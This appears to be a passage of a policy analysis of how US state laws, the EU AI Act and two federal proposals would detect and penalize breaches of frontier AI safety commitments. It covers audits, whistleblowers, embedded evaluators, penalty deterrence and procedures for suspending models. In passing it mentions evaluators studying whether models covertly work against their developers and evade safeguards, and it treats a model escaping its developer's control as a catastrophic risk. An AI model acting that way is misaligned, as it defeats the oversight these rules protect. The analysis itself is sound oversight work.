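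### What an Illinois auditor can see

Illinois's main addition to the California and New York model is a compulsory audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire a third party every year to check its compliance. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. This could make breaches of a company's framework much easier to discover, because an outsider will compare what the company promised with what it did.

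The audit covers section 10 of the act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the act does not require the auditor to check whether the company reported incidents to the state. The auditor will probably still look at how the company identifies incidents, since the framework must describe this.

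The auditor writes a report that covers:

- whether the developer substantially complied with section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority
- the audit's methods, the information it drew on and any conflicts of interest

Nothing on this list requires an assessment of the framework's quality, so a company could faithfully follow a lax framework and get an excellent report. The list also omits the duty to flag passages too vague to check, which was in the audit clause that California dropped.

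Illinois tried to make auditors independent. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient, a problem economists had studied years earlier in an experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, India.

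State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions in that version too. If the auditor found that the developer had broken a cybersecurity promise, the developer might argue that the details were too sensitive to share.

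The attorney general could probably still get the full report in an investigation. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. Illinois also exempted unredacted reports "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general from public disclosure, which suggests legislators expected officials to obtain some. The redacted version might then prompt an investigation, if it contains enough to make an official suspicious.

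Legislators added several of these details late. According to the Daily Herald, they wrote the amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. Some of these changes may simply have made the law workable, since the emergency agency was among those with concerns. Because of the delay, no company has yet had to undergo a compulsory audit.

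### Which employees can speak up

An employee may know about a breach long before an auditor or a regulator does. SB 53 gives special protections only to staff who handle incident risk, but those protections are fairly strong. A worker who sues over a dismissal must show that reporting the problem more likely than not contributed to it. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Courts can order temporary relief during the case, and a worker who wins can recover legal fees.

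An engineer who trains models and sees a colleague skip a test may fall outside the group of staff SB 53 covers. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of law. SB 53 also protects the staff it covers when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that breaks no rule. This matters because SB 53 permits a company to release a dangerous model if the company's framework allows it.

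Illinois uses the same narrow definition but gives employees weaker remedies. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, while Illinois expressly rules out private suits under its act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the three state laws. A dismissed employee in Illinois would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, so an employee there also depends on general employment law.

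The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people. It applies to breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. But most companies that train frontier models are American, and the directive may do little to help an engineer in San Francisco.

### Powers to investigate, and people to use them

SB 53 doesn't give any official new power to demand documents. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under older California law, but an investigator needs some reason to start looking. SB 53 also lets large developers replace the three-month schedule for reporting on risk from internal use with a reasonable schedule of their own. In New York and Illinois, a developer needs the agency's agreement to change the schedule.

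New York's office can also use its rulemaking power to ask for more, including information about what happened after an incident. But the amended act lets the office impose penalties only for problems with the ownership filing and the related fees, and leaves the more serious violations to the attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) is therefore right about rulemaking but overstates enforcement when it describes the Department of Financial Services as having "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority".

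The European Commission has much stronger powers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require a developer to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. A developer that refuses, or supplies misleading information, faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks a safety duty. This largely removes the incentive to stay silent, which remains under SB 53 because hiding a breach adds at most $1 million to the penalty.

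These powers are of little use without staff who understand the subject. None of the three state laws requires a set number of inspectors. New York and Illinois provide money by making large frontier developers share the cost of administering the law. Companies can't withhold this money to punish a strict regulator, so it seems unlikely to create the dependence that critics of regulatory capture worry about. California's SB 53 has no such fee. Reports under that law go to an office that also handles earthquakes and wildfires, and the office will have to find AI expertise within its ordinary budget.

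### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some companies began in late 2026 to let outsiders see far more than American law requires. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

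Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. Illinois has a similar rule for auditors, but an Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, while METR assesses how risky the models are.

Two documents METR published on 5 November illustrate what such access can reveal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR reached this view using a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. A California official reading Anthropic's published summaries would have had little chance of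 spotting the same problem.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping rival developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the important evidence it was unable to discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence they cannot see.

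On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months at the company studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success.

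Outsiders who are given access may still be limited in what they can publish, as Apollo's terms with OpenAI show. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal, which should discourage frivolous refusals. But investigators often first hear of a problem from an employee, and some of these problems leave no documents behind.

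Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Each assessor has a limited topic and agreed materials. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. His reading of the terms seems fair, though a narrow assessment with good access may find more than a broad one without it.

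Embedded evaluators mainly raise the chance that someone outside the company learns of a breach. They raise the chance of a penalty less, because no state law requires them to tell the attorney general what they find. SB 53's whistleblower protections probably would not cover them, because an evaluator who works for METR is not an employee of the developer, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. Companies also host evaluators voluntarily, so they can decline to renew the arrangement after a critical report.

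### What can stop a case

Finding a breach doesn't guarantee a penalty, because in all three states only the attorney general can seek the main ones. An attorney general who has other priorities, too few lawyers or political reasons to avoid a fight with a large local employer may not seek them. The watchdog group that in February accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 could publish its allegations, but it couldn't sue under that law.

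New York and Illinois expressly state that their acts create no private right to sue. Allowing private suits would make enforcement more likely, since victims, competitors and advocacy groups could bring cases that a state declined. It would also invite weak cases from lawyers hoping for a settlement, which is a common reason for ruling private suits out. In the EU, only the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models. Companies that build products on those models can lodge complaints, and a panel of independent scientists can issue alerts, so the Commission would at least find it harder to claim that it had no warning.

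False statements about risk are hard to punish because all three state laws excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If a company states that its models are below a threshold and an evaluator thinks they may have crossed it, an attorney general would have to show that the company's view was unreasonable or dishonest. In its disagreement with Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence had multiple plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain, which would help the defence.

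The good-faith exception applies only to statements. A company that breaks its framework through an honest mistake is still liable, although the court would presumably set a lower penalty. The EU is more lenient about mistakes, since the Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

Companies can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the removed text for five years. But no official has to approve a redaction, so a company could remove a passage that would reveal a breach, and the attorney general would need some other reason to ask for it.

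Two less noticed provisions of SB 53 concern the federal government. If California lets a company follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, breaking those rules still violates SB 53, so the state can act. The other provision could block a case, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The California Legislature did not limit this exception to military or classified work, so a federal agency could remove a developer's state reporting duty through a contract, perhaps without intending to.

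### What the maximum penalties amount to

Anthropic has published recent accounts, so it is a convenient example for judging the size of these penalties. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That is about $128,000 a minute. The $1 million maximum in SB 53 equals roughly eight minutes of that revenue, and a thousandth of the smallest property loss that the law counts as catastrophic.

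Suppose Anthropic could gain $50 million by releasing a model without a safety delay that its framework requires. This is a modest assumption. If a new model raised revenue by 5%, it would bring in about $9 million a day, so skipping a delay of five or six days would gain $50 million. Using revenue instead of profit overstates the gain, but the calculation also leaves out customers the company might permanently lose to rivals during a delay.

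| Law | Maximum penalty (F) | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Break-even probability for B = $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | 5,000% (cannot deter) |
| RAISE and SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | 5,000% (cannot deter) |
| RAISE and SB 315, each later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | 1,667% (cannot deter) |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Daily rate × number of days | Depends on the length of the breach | Cannot deter until the total passes $50 million |
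| EU AI Act, fine based on 2025 turnover | About $170 million | 22 hours | 30% |
| EU AI Act, fine based on 2026 turnover | About $1.5 billion | 8 days | 3% |

The state penalties could not deter this breach even if the attorney general won every case. If all three states punished the same first violation, the total would be $3 million. The New York figures come from the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators removed larger maximums during drafting, $10 million in California and $30 million in New York, but those would also have been too small.

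State penalties look more reasonable for duties that are cheaper to meet. If a company could save $100,000 by not writing a transparency report, it would break even under SB 53 at a 10% chance of being penalized, and the state would almost certainly notice that the report was missing. SB 53's penalties are therefore probably large enough to make companies publish documents, but they are far too small, on their own, to make a company keep a promise that delays an important release.

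A daily penalty, as in the FRONTIER Act, has the advantage of growing while the breach continues. For the total to pass $50 million in a 30-day breach, the rate would have to exceed about $1.7 million a day. New York and Illinois already have a daily penalty for failing to file the ownership statement, but at $1,000 a day it would take 137 years to reach $50 million.

The EU is the only jurisdiction here where the maximum fine for a single breach exceeds the assumed gain. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover "in the preceding financial year" or €15 million, whichever is higher. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has read similar wording to mean the last full business year before the Commission's decision. If the Court reads the AI Act the same way, the maximum for a fine imposed in December 2026 would depend on turnover in 2025, and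 the maximum for one imposed in January 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026.

For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, that month could change the maximum fine about ninefold. Fortune put Anthropic's revenue at $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Four such quarters give a rough 2025 total of $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is $168 million. The growth rates Fortune reported imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion.

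A fine based on the previous year's turnover can be small compared with what a fast-growing company now earns. Under the same assumptions, a 30-day delay would cost Anthropic about $277 million. That is more than the maximum fine on 2025 turnover, so Anthropic would gain from the breach even if it were certain to be fined. If the fine were based on 2026 turnover, Anthropic would break even at an 18% chance of receiving the maximum. But investigations often take more than a year, and the maximum rises as the company's turnover grows. A slow investigation of a growing company could therefore end in a larger fine than a quick one, although the company would also be in breach for longer.

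These are maximums. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and each state law ties the penalty to the severity of the violation. A company estimating its own risk would probably use a much lower F, which would raise every break-even probability.

### Costs the formula leaves out

The table treats the breach as one violation, but an attorney general might count several. SB 53 sets its maximum penalty "per violation" and doesn't define how to count violations. Releasing a model without a promised test might be one violation, or one for each day until the company runs the test. If punishment were certain, it would take 50 violations for the maximum penalties to reach $50 million in California, and 18 in New York, where every violation after the first can cost $3 million. If p were only 9%, it would take 556 violations in California for the expected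 penalties to reach that amount.

California courts have sometimes counted a very large number of violations in a single case. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations. That case involved a huge number of separate marketing messages and was brought under older consumer laws. A frontier developer publishes a handful of safety documents a year, so counts in the hundreds seem unlikely unless a court treats each day of a breach as a separate violation.

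The formula also assumes that the company keeps its gain after the state catches it. That fits the penalty clauses in the three state laws, which authorize only monetary penalties, not orders to halt a release. Gluck's chart in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists injunctive relief (a court order to stop or correct conduct) among New York's remedies, but the final section 1427 doesn't include it. A state might still obtain such an order under its general business laws.

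The Commission can go further. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it acted early enough to cancel the whole gain, the company would keep B only when it escaped punishment. The breach would then pay if (1 − p) × B > p × F, and the break-even probability would be

p* = B / (B + F)

An order to undo the breach, if it cancelled the whole $50 million gain, would lower the break-even probability from 30% to about 23% with the fine based on 2025 turnover. Under SB 53, the probability would fall from an impossible 5,000% to 98%. Such an order can therefore matter more than the fine when the fine is small, although few regulators act fast enough to cancel a gain completely.

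Damage to its reputation may well cost a company more than any state penalty. If a company worth $500 billion lost a tenth of a percent of its value after a safety scandal, its owners would lose $500 million, ten times the assumed gain. Business customers might leave and safety researchers might resign. But much of this would happen without the law, so it belongs to the baseline. The law adds to the damage by making companies reveal information that the public would not otherwise see, or by letting an attorney general confirm an accusation that people might have dismissed. Confidential incident reports do little to inform the public or to confirm such accusations.

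People who suffer harm can also sue under ordinary civil law, and SB 53 expressly leaves their existing rights intact. A plaintiff might cite a developer's breach of its own framework as evidence of carelessness. Damages could far exceed $1 million, but the plaintiff must show an injury and prove that the developer caused it, so a company that skips a test without causing harm would not face such a suit. New York's act expressly preserves the developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

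Decision-makers inside a company may weigh the consequences of a violation differently than the company would. The state penalties fall on the developer, so a manager who skips a test to meet a deadline might collect a bonus while shareholders pay the fine. A compliance officer could have the opposite incentive, because a public violation might end their career even if the fine is trivial. Many managers also obey laws simply because they are laws, which the formula doesn't account for.

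Securities law could matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public. Investors who lose money because of a materially false statement can sue without waiting for an attorney general, and federal regulators can act as well. A company that told investors it followed its safety framework when it didn't could owe them far more than SB 53's maximum penalty. But these suits depend on deception, so a company that published a lax framework, followed it and described it accurately would owe its investors nothing, even if its models were dangerous.

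## Two federal proposals: the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

None of the three state laws contains a procedure for taking a dangerous model out of use. Both main federal proposals do, but they differ over whether an official or a judge makes the first decision. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a complete bill, while Anthropic's draft is a 37-page working document with no sponsor or bill number. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that the draft's findings section is empty, its penalty amounts are blank or in brackets, and the word "Anthropic" does not appear in it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson nevertheless confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act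 on".

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^25 training operations |
| Size test for developers | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years; the strictest duties start at $5 billion and $10 billion | $500 million in revenue |
| Choice of evaluator | The developer picks a licensed organisation | The developer picks an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department |
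| Licensing of evaluators | Commerce grants licences and can revoke them | None; evaluators certify themselves |
| Frequency of evaluation | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Blocking power | The Commerce Secretary orders a suspension and courts review it later | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million a day for defying a suspension | Blank or in brackets |
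| State rules preempted | Risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | The same, plus state suspensions of a model over catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Required |
| Later tightening | Regulations can raise standards for frameworks and evaluators, but can only narrow coverage | Only Congress can set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

Anthropic's draft bill sets the stricter computing threshold. By CSIS's May 2026 count, the FRONTIER Act would have covered three models and the draft about eighteen, though some of those may come from developers too small to meet the revenue test.

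The FRONTIER Act is better at covering companies that spend heavily but sell little. A laboratory with $60 million in sales and $3 billion in training costs over three years would count as a large developer under the Act, but it would avoid the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois, where the threshold is $500 million in annual revenue.

The FRONTIER Act also closes SB 53's gap on cyberattacks that humans direct. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's help with a "cyber weapon", whether or not a human directs the attack, unless that help is publicly available.

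### Evaluators and the standard they apply

The FRONTIER Act requires every large developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether it followed its own framework, much as Illinois does. A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first, and officials can demand the unredacted version. Anthropic's current arrangement with METR gives officials no right to receive the report when Anthropic does or to demand an unredacted version.

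Commerce may license an IVO only if it finds that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and has adequate methods. Commerce must revoke the licence if models the IVO approved turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The developer still chooses and pays the IVO, but a lenient IVO could lose its licence and therefore its whole business.

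Anthropic's draft has no such check. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as Hashim quotes him. The draft forbids payment that depends on an evaluation's result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time, as with Illinois's auditors.

The two proposals also measure the 72-hour deadline for urgent warnings from different points. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of determining that it exists. Anthropic's draft, as Bot Mutiny describes it, gives evaluators 72 hours from the end of their assessment. An evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it.

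One clause of the FRONTIER Act makes IVOs less accountable. A licensed IVO is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable case for some protection, since few organisations would review frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But under this clause, a careless IVO would risk only its licence.

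The IVO measures a company against what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A company meets this standard if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Let B be the expected benefits, L the damage from a catastrophe and q its probability. If the evaluator simply compares expected values, the model passes when

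B > q × L, or q < B / L

Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would pass if the probability of catastrophe were below 5%. At 1%, the expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass even if the developer had refused to install a $100 million safeguard that would halve the probability and prevent $5 billion in expected damage. The refusal doesn't affect the result because the standard compares only total benefits and total expected damage. Under SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, it probably would have mattered that the developer left out such a cheap precaution.

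The standard also allows more danger from more valuable models, which may well be the most dangerous ones. It doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a developer might include its own profits while other people bear the risk. Evaluators who can test whether a model can help someone work with viruses may not know how to forecast its effect on the economy. Even so, a poor standard of acceptable risk improves on SB 53, which has none, because it forces someone outside the company to make a judgement.

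The FRONTIER Act is weaker on what happens after a bad judgement. For the earlier example of a model that helps a novice make a dangerous virus, the IVO would report that the model's safeguards were inadequate and recommend better ones. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have a week to state whether this was enough, and the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted report.

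The bill is much stronger on procedure than on results. It would penalize very large developers for failing to hire an IVO, withholding access, or failing to answer or publish reports, but it has no fine for an inadequate response. The government could otherwise only issue an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. For lesser dangers, the IVO's verdict works as a form of expert disclosure.

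### Where the official summary departs from the bill

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* is mostly accurate, but it differs from the text of this bill in a few ways that matter. According to the summary, a developer's framework must meet the minimum requirements that Commerce sets by regulation. Section 3 of the bill requires Commerce to set those requirements, but section 4, which creates the developer's duty, never mentions them. Section 4's penalty clause applies to violations of "this section".

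Courts would probably treat the minimum requirements as binding, since the requirements would otherwise serve little purpose. But a company facing a large fine could argue that it had complied with section 4 and that nothing authorised a penalty for breaking the regulation. Congress should settle the matter by adding a few words to section 4, because federal minimums are the main difference between this framework duty and SB 53's.

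The summary also overstates IVOs' access to companies, describing it as "at any time". The bill provides "timely access upon request" and lets developers impose reasonable security rules. The summary omits IVOs' immunity from lawsuits. It does mention that Commerce may raise the coverage thresholds and adds that they should be "calibrated to reach" dangerous developers, but raising a threshold can only release developers from the law.

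### Two ways to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension would work like this:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This may follow a referral from an IVO, but it doesn't have to.
2. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The order can cover training, release or use inside the company, or only particular users or purposes.
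4. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and bears the burden of showing that the evidence is adequate.
5. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable.
6. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

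If a developer waited until the tenth day to ask for a hearing, it might not get an answer until the fortieth, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order. Together, the provisional and final orders could keep a model out of use for 135 days before the Secretary needed new findings. Until the Secretary issued the final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A court could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, not merely because the judge disagreed with it.

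Anthropic's draft reverses the order of events:

1. Commerce prepares a detailed case that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
2. Commerce petitions the same Washington court. It can't simply rely on what the evaluator found.
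3. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It must also consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public.
4. If Commerce wins, the court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Both proposals use the word "imminent", but it is less restrictive in the FRONTIER Act. That bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition requires only a present risk, which is much easier to show than a disaster about to happen. A model with weak safeguards against helping users make viruses might qualify on the day of its release. Courts could well demand more, given how drastic the remedy is.

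Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. A judge could consider the second harm anyway, since Commerce's whole case would be about it. But if the statute lists only the harm of blocking a model, judges may give that harm more weight. Courts have already made one American chemicals law hard to use by demanding too much proof from regulators.

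Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a compromise. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his replies. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial, that the law should guard against its abuse, and that courts should apply a meaningful standard. He accepted that the standard can't be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. He compared the procedure to the emergency rules for workplace safety and chemical hazards.

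Mowshowitz thinks the comparison fails because those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. He points out that workplace regulators can get a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer, so even in Cimino's example, the government can shut things down very quickly.

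A rough calculation with invented numbers helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a court needs ten days to decide, and there is a 1% chance that the model causes a $100 billion disaster in that time. The expected cost of waiting is $1 billion. A 45-day suspension of a model that earns $9 million a day costs about $400 million, so suspending first is better. If the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the expected cost of waiting falls to $10 million, and waiting is better. On these numbers, acting first seems to make most sense for the largest disasters, which are the ones Mowshowitz has in mind.

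Anthropic has reason to fear quick action by officials. Bot Mutiny relates that over the summer, export controls shut down two of the company's most advanced models after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between the company and the administration. Hashim concludes that Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. That seems likely, but the fear is reasonable. A Commerce Secretary answers to the president, and could use a 45-day suspension, or just the threat of one, to punish a company for its politics.

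The FRONTIER Act also has some protection against this. It makes its own procedure the only way any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued outside the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. If the summer's export controls rested largely on such a risk, Anthropic could have challenged them under this clause. The clause wouldn't help a company if officials had a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign rival.

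Anthropic's draft also bars other federal departments and officials from suspending a model. Cimino wrote that the court procedure doesn't replace export controls or other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with the draft as Politico described it, since the summer's export controls had the effect of a suspension. If Anthropic means to preserve those powers, the text should list them.

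Suspending a model before any court review seems right in an emergency, but 45 days is a long time without one. Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model at once and require a court to review the evidence within a week or two, which neither proposal does.

### Preemption as subtraction

A federal law that preempts state rules has a net effect equal to the duties it adds minus the duties it removes. A long list of new federal duties can therefore mislead, because some of them may only replace state duties that companies already have. The calculation for the FRONTIER Act looks like this:

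| Subject | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer writes and follows it | The same, with federal minimum requirements | Gain, if the minimums bind |
| Incident reports | 15 days or 72 hours; weight theft counts only if it injures someone | 72 hours; weight theft always counts | Gain |
| Outside review | Compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 | Compliance audit for all large developers; IVO for the largest | Gain |
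| Suspension of a model | No procedure | Emergency orders | Gain |
| False statements about risk | Ban covers statements made anywhere | Ban covers knowing falsehoods in reports on new models | Probably a loss |
| Whistleblowers | Protection in California and Illinois | No provision | Little change if the state rules survive |
| Future state rules on these subjects | Allowed | Barred | Loss of unknown size |

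The result is an improvement on today's laws. The FRONTIER Act's penalties also grow daily, unlike the main state ones, although $1 million a day is still below the $1.7 million needed to deter the breach in the earlier example. Courts could order a developer to comply as well as fine it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and bring cases, so the states would keep a role in enforcement. However, a state couldn't start a case over a violation while the federal attorney general was suing over it, and would have to pause any case it had already started.

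The last row of the table makes the overall result uncertain. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and Illinois added compulsory audits less than a year later. If states would have continued at that pace, the FRONTIER Act would block rules that nobody has written yet. For this reason, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the preemption in an earlier version, the June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, made it worse than nothing as written. He still called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed.

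That verdict may not apply to the July bill. The June draft would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its ban on state laws never expires. Some of the strictest state duties might survive it. A law that banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, like the original RAISE Act, would not clearly fall under disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. A developer would surely argue that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme, and might win.

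The word "new" in the preemption clause causes another problem. The clause would stop states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, but those laws would already exist when the FRONTIER Act passed. California could argue that SB 53's obligations weren't new. Congress should replace "new" if it wants to avoid a lawsuit over the word.

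The clause also has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework, and Commerce would have 180 days to create a channel for incident reports. If courts decided that SB 53 counted as new, California's framework duty could end a year before the federal one began.

The case for a single standard is mostly practical. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which the bill's main sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, argued that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". A model trained in California can harm people in Ohio, where no frontier law protects them. They added that a policy needs both parties' support to last. This argument has some merit, since a later Congress or a hostile court could undo a patchwork of state laws.

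The July bill's more obvious omission is whistleblower protections, which the June draft included, according to DLA Piper. State protections would probably survive, because they cover disclosures by employees, while the preemption clause covers disclosures by developers. But an engineer in Texas who saw a colleague fake an audit record would gain no protection from the federal law. The omission also weakens the audits, since auditors often depend on employees to tell them where to look.

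Anthropic's draft requires protection for whistleblowers, and Hashim considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Its incident deadline is weaker, at 15 days, according to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese-language analysis of the draft. It is hard to estimate how much the draft would add at the federal level while its penalty amounts are missing. If Congress set the penalty at $1 million per breach, the draft would provide little more deterrence than the state laws it removed.

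The draft would remove more state authority. It would preempt SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin thinks this probably makes it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is today, and he is right at least about state courts. Whether the new federal procedure makes up for that loss depends on how often Commerce could meet the procedure's conditions.

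Cimino replied that federal law should override state law only in exchange for a very strong national standard, and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He promised to revise the wording so that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought the revision would be an improvement but still unacceptable, because he doesn't consider the draft a very strong standard.

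Cimino also said that some members of Congress won't vote for a safety bill unless it limits regulation somewhere. If he is right, a bill without preemption may never pass, and comparing the FRONTIER Act with an ideal law is unhelpful. But legislators are also pushing in the other direction. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a separate bill, and Senator Maria Cantwell wants the government to play a larger role in reviewing models. A weak draft from a company known for favouring regulation makes Cantwell's position harder to defend.

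### Which rules can become stricter later

AI changes so quickly that a good rule from 2026 may be useless by 2029. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department update its requirements for safety frameworks, assessments and IVO licences without a new vote in Congress. The department must review the framework requirements at least once a year. Officials could use these powers to demand far more than the bill itself does, or do only the minimum, depending on how committed they are.

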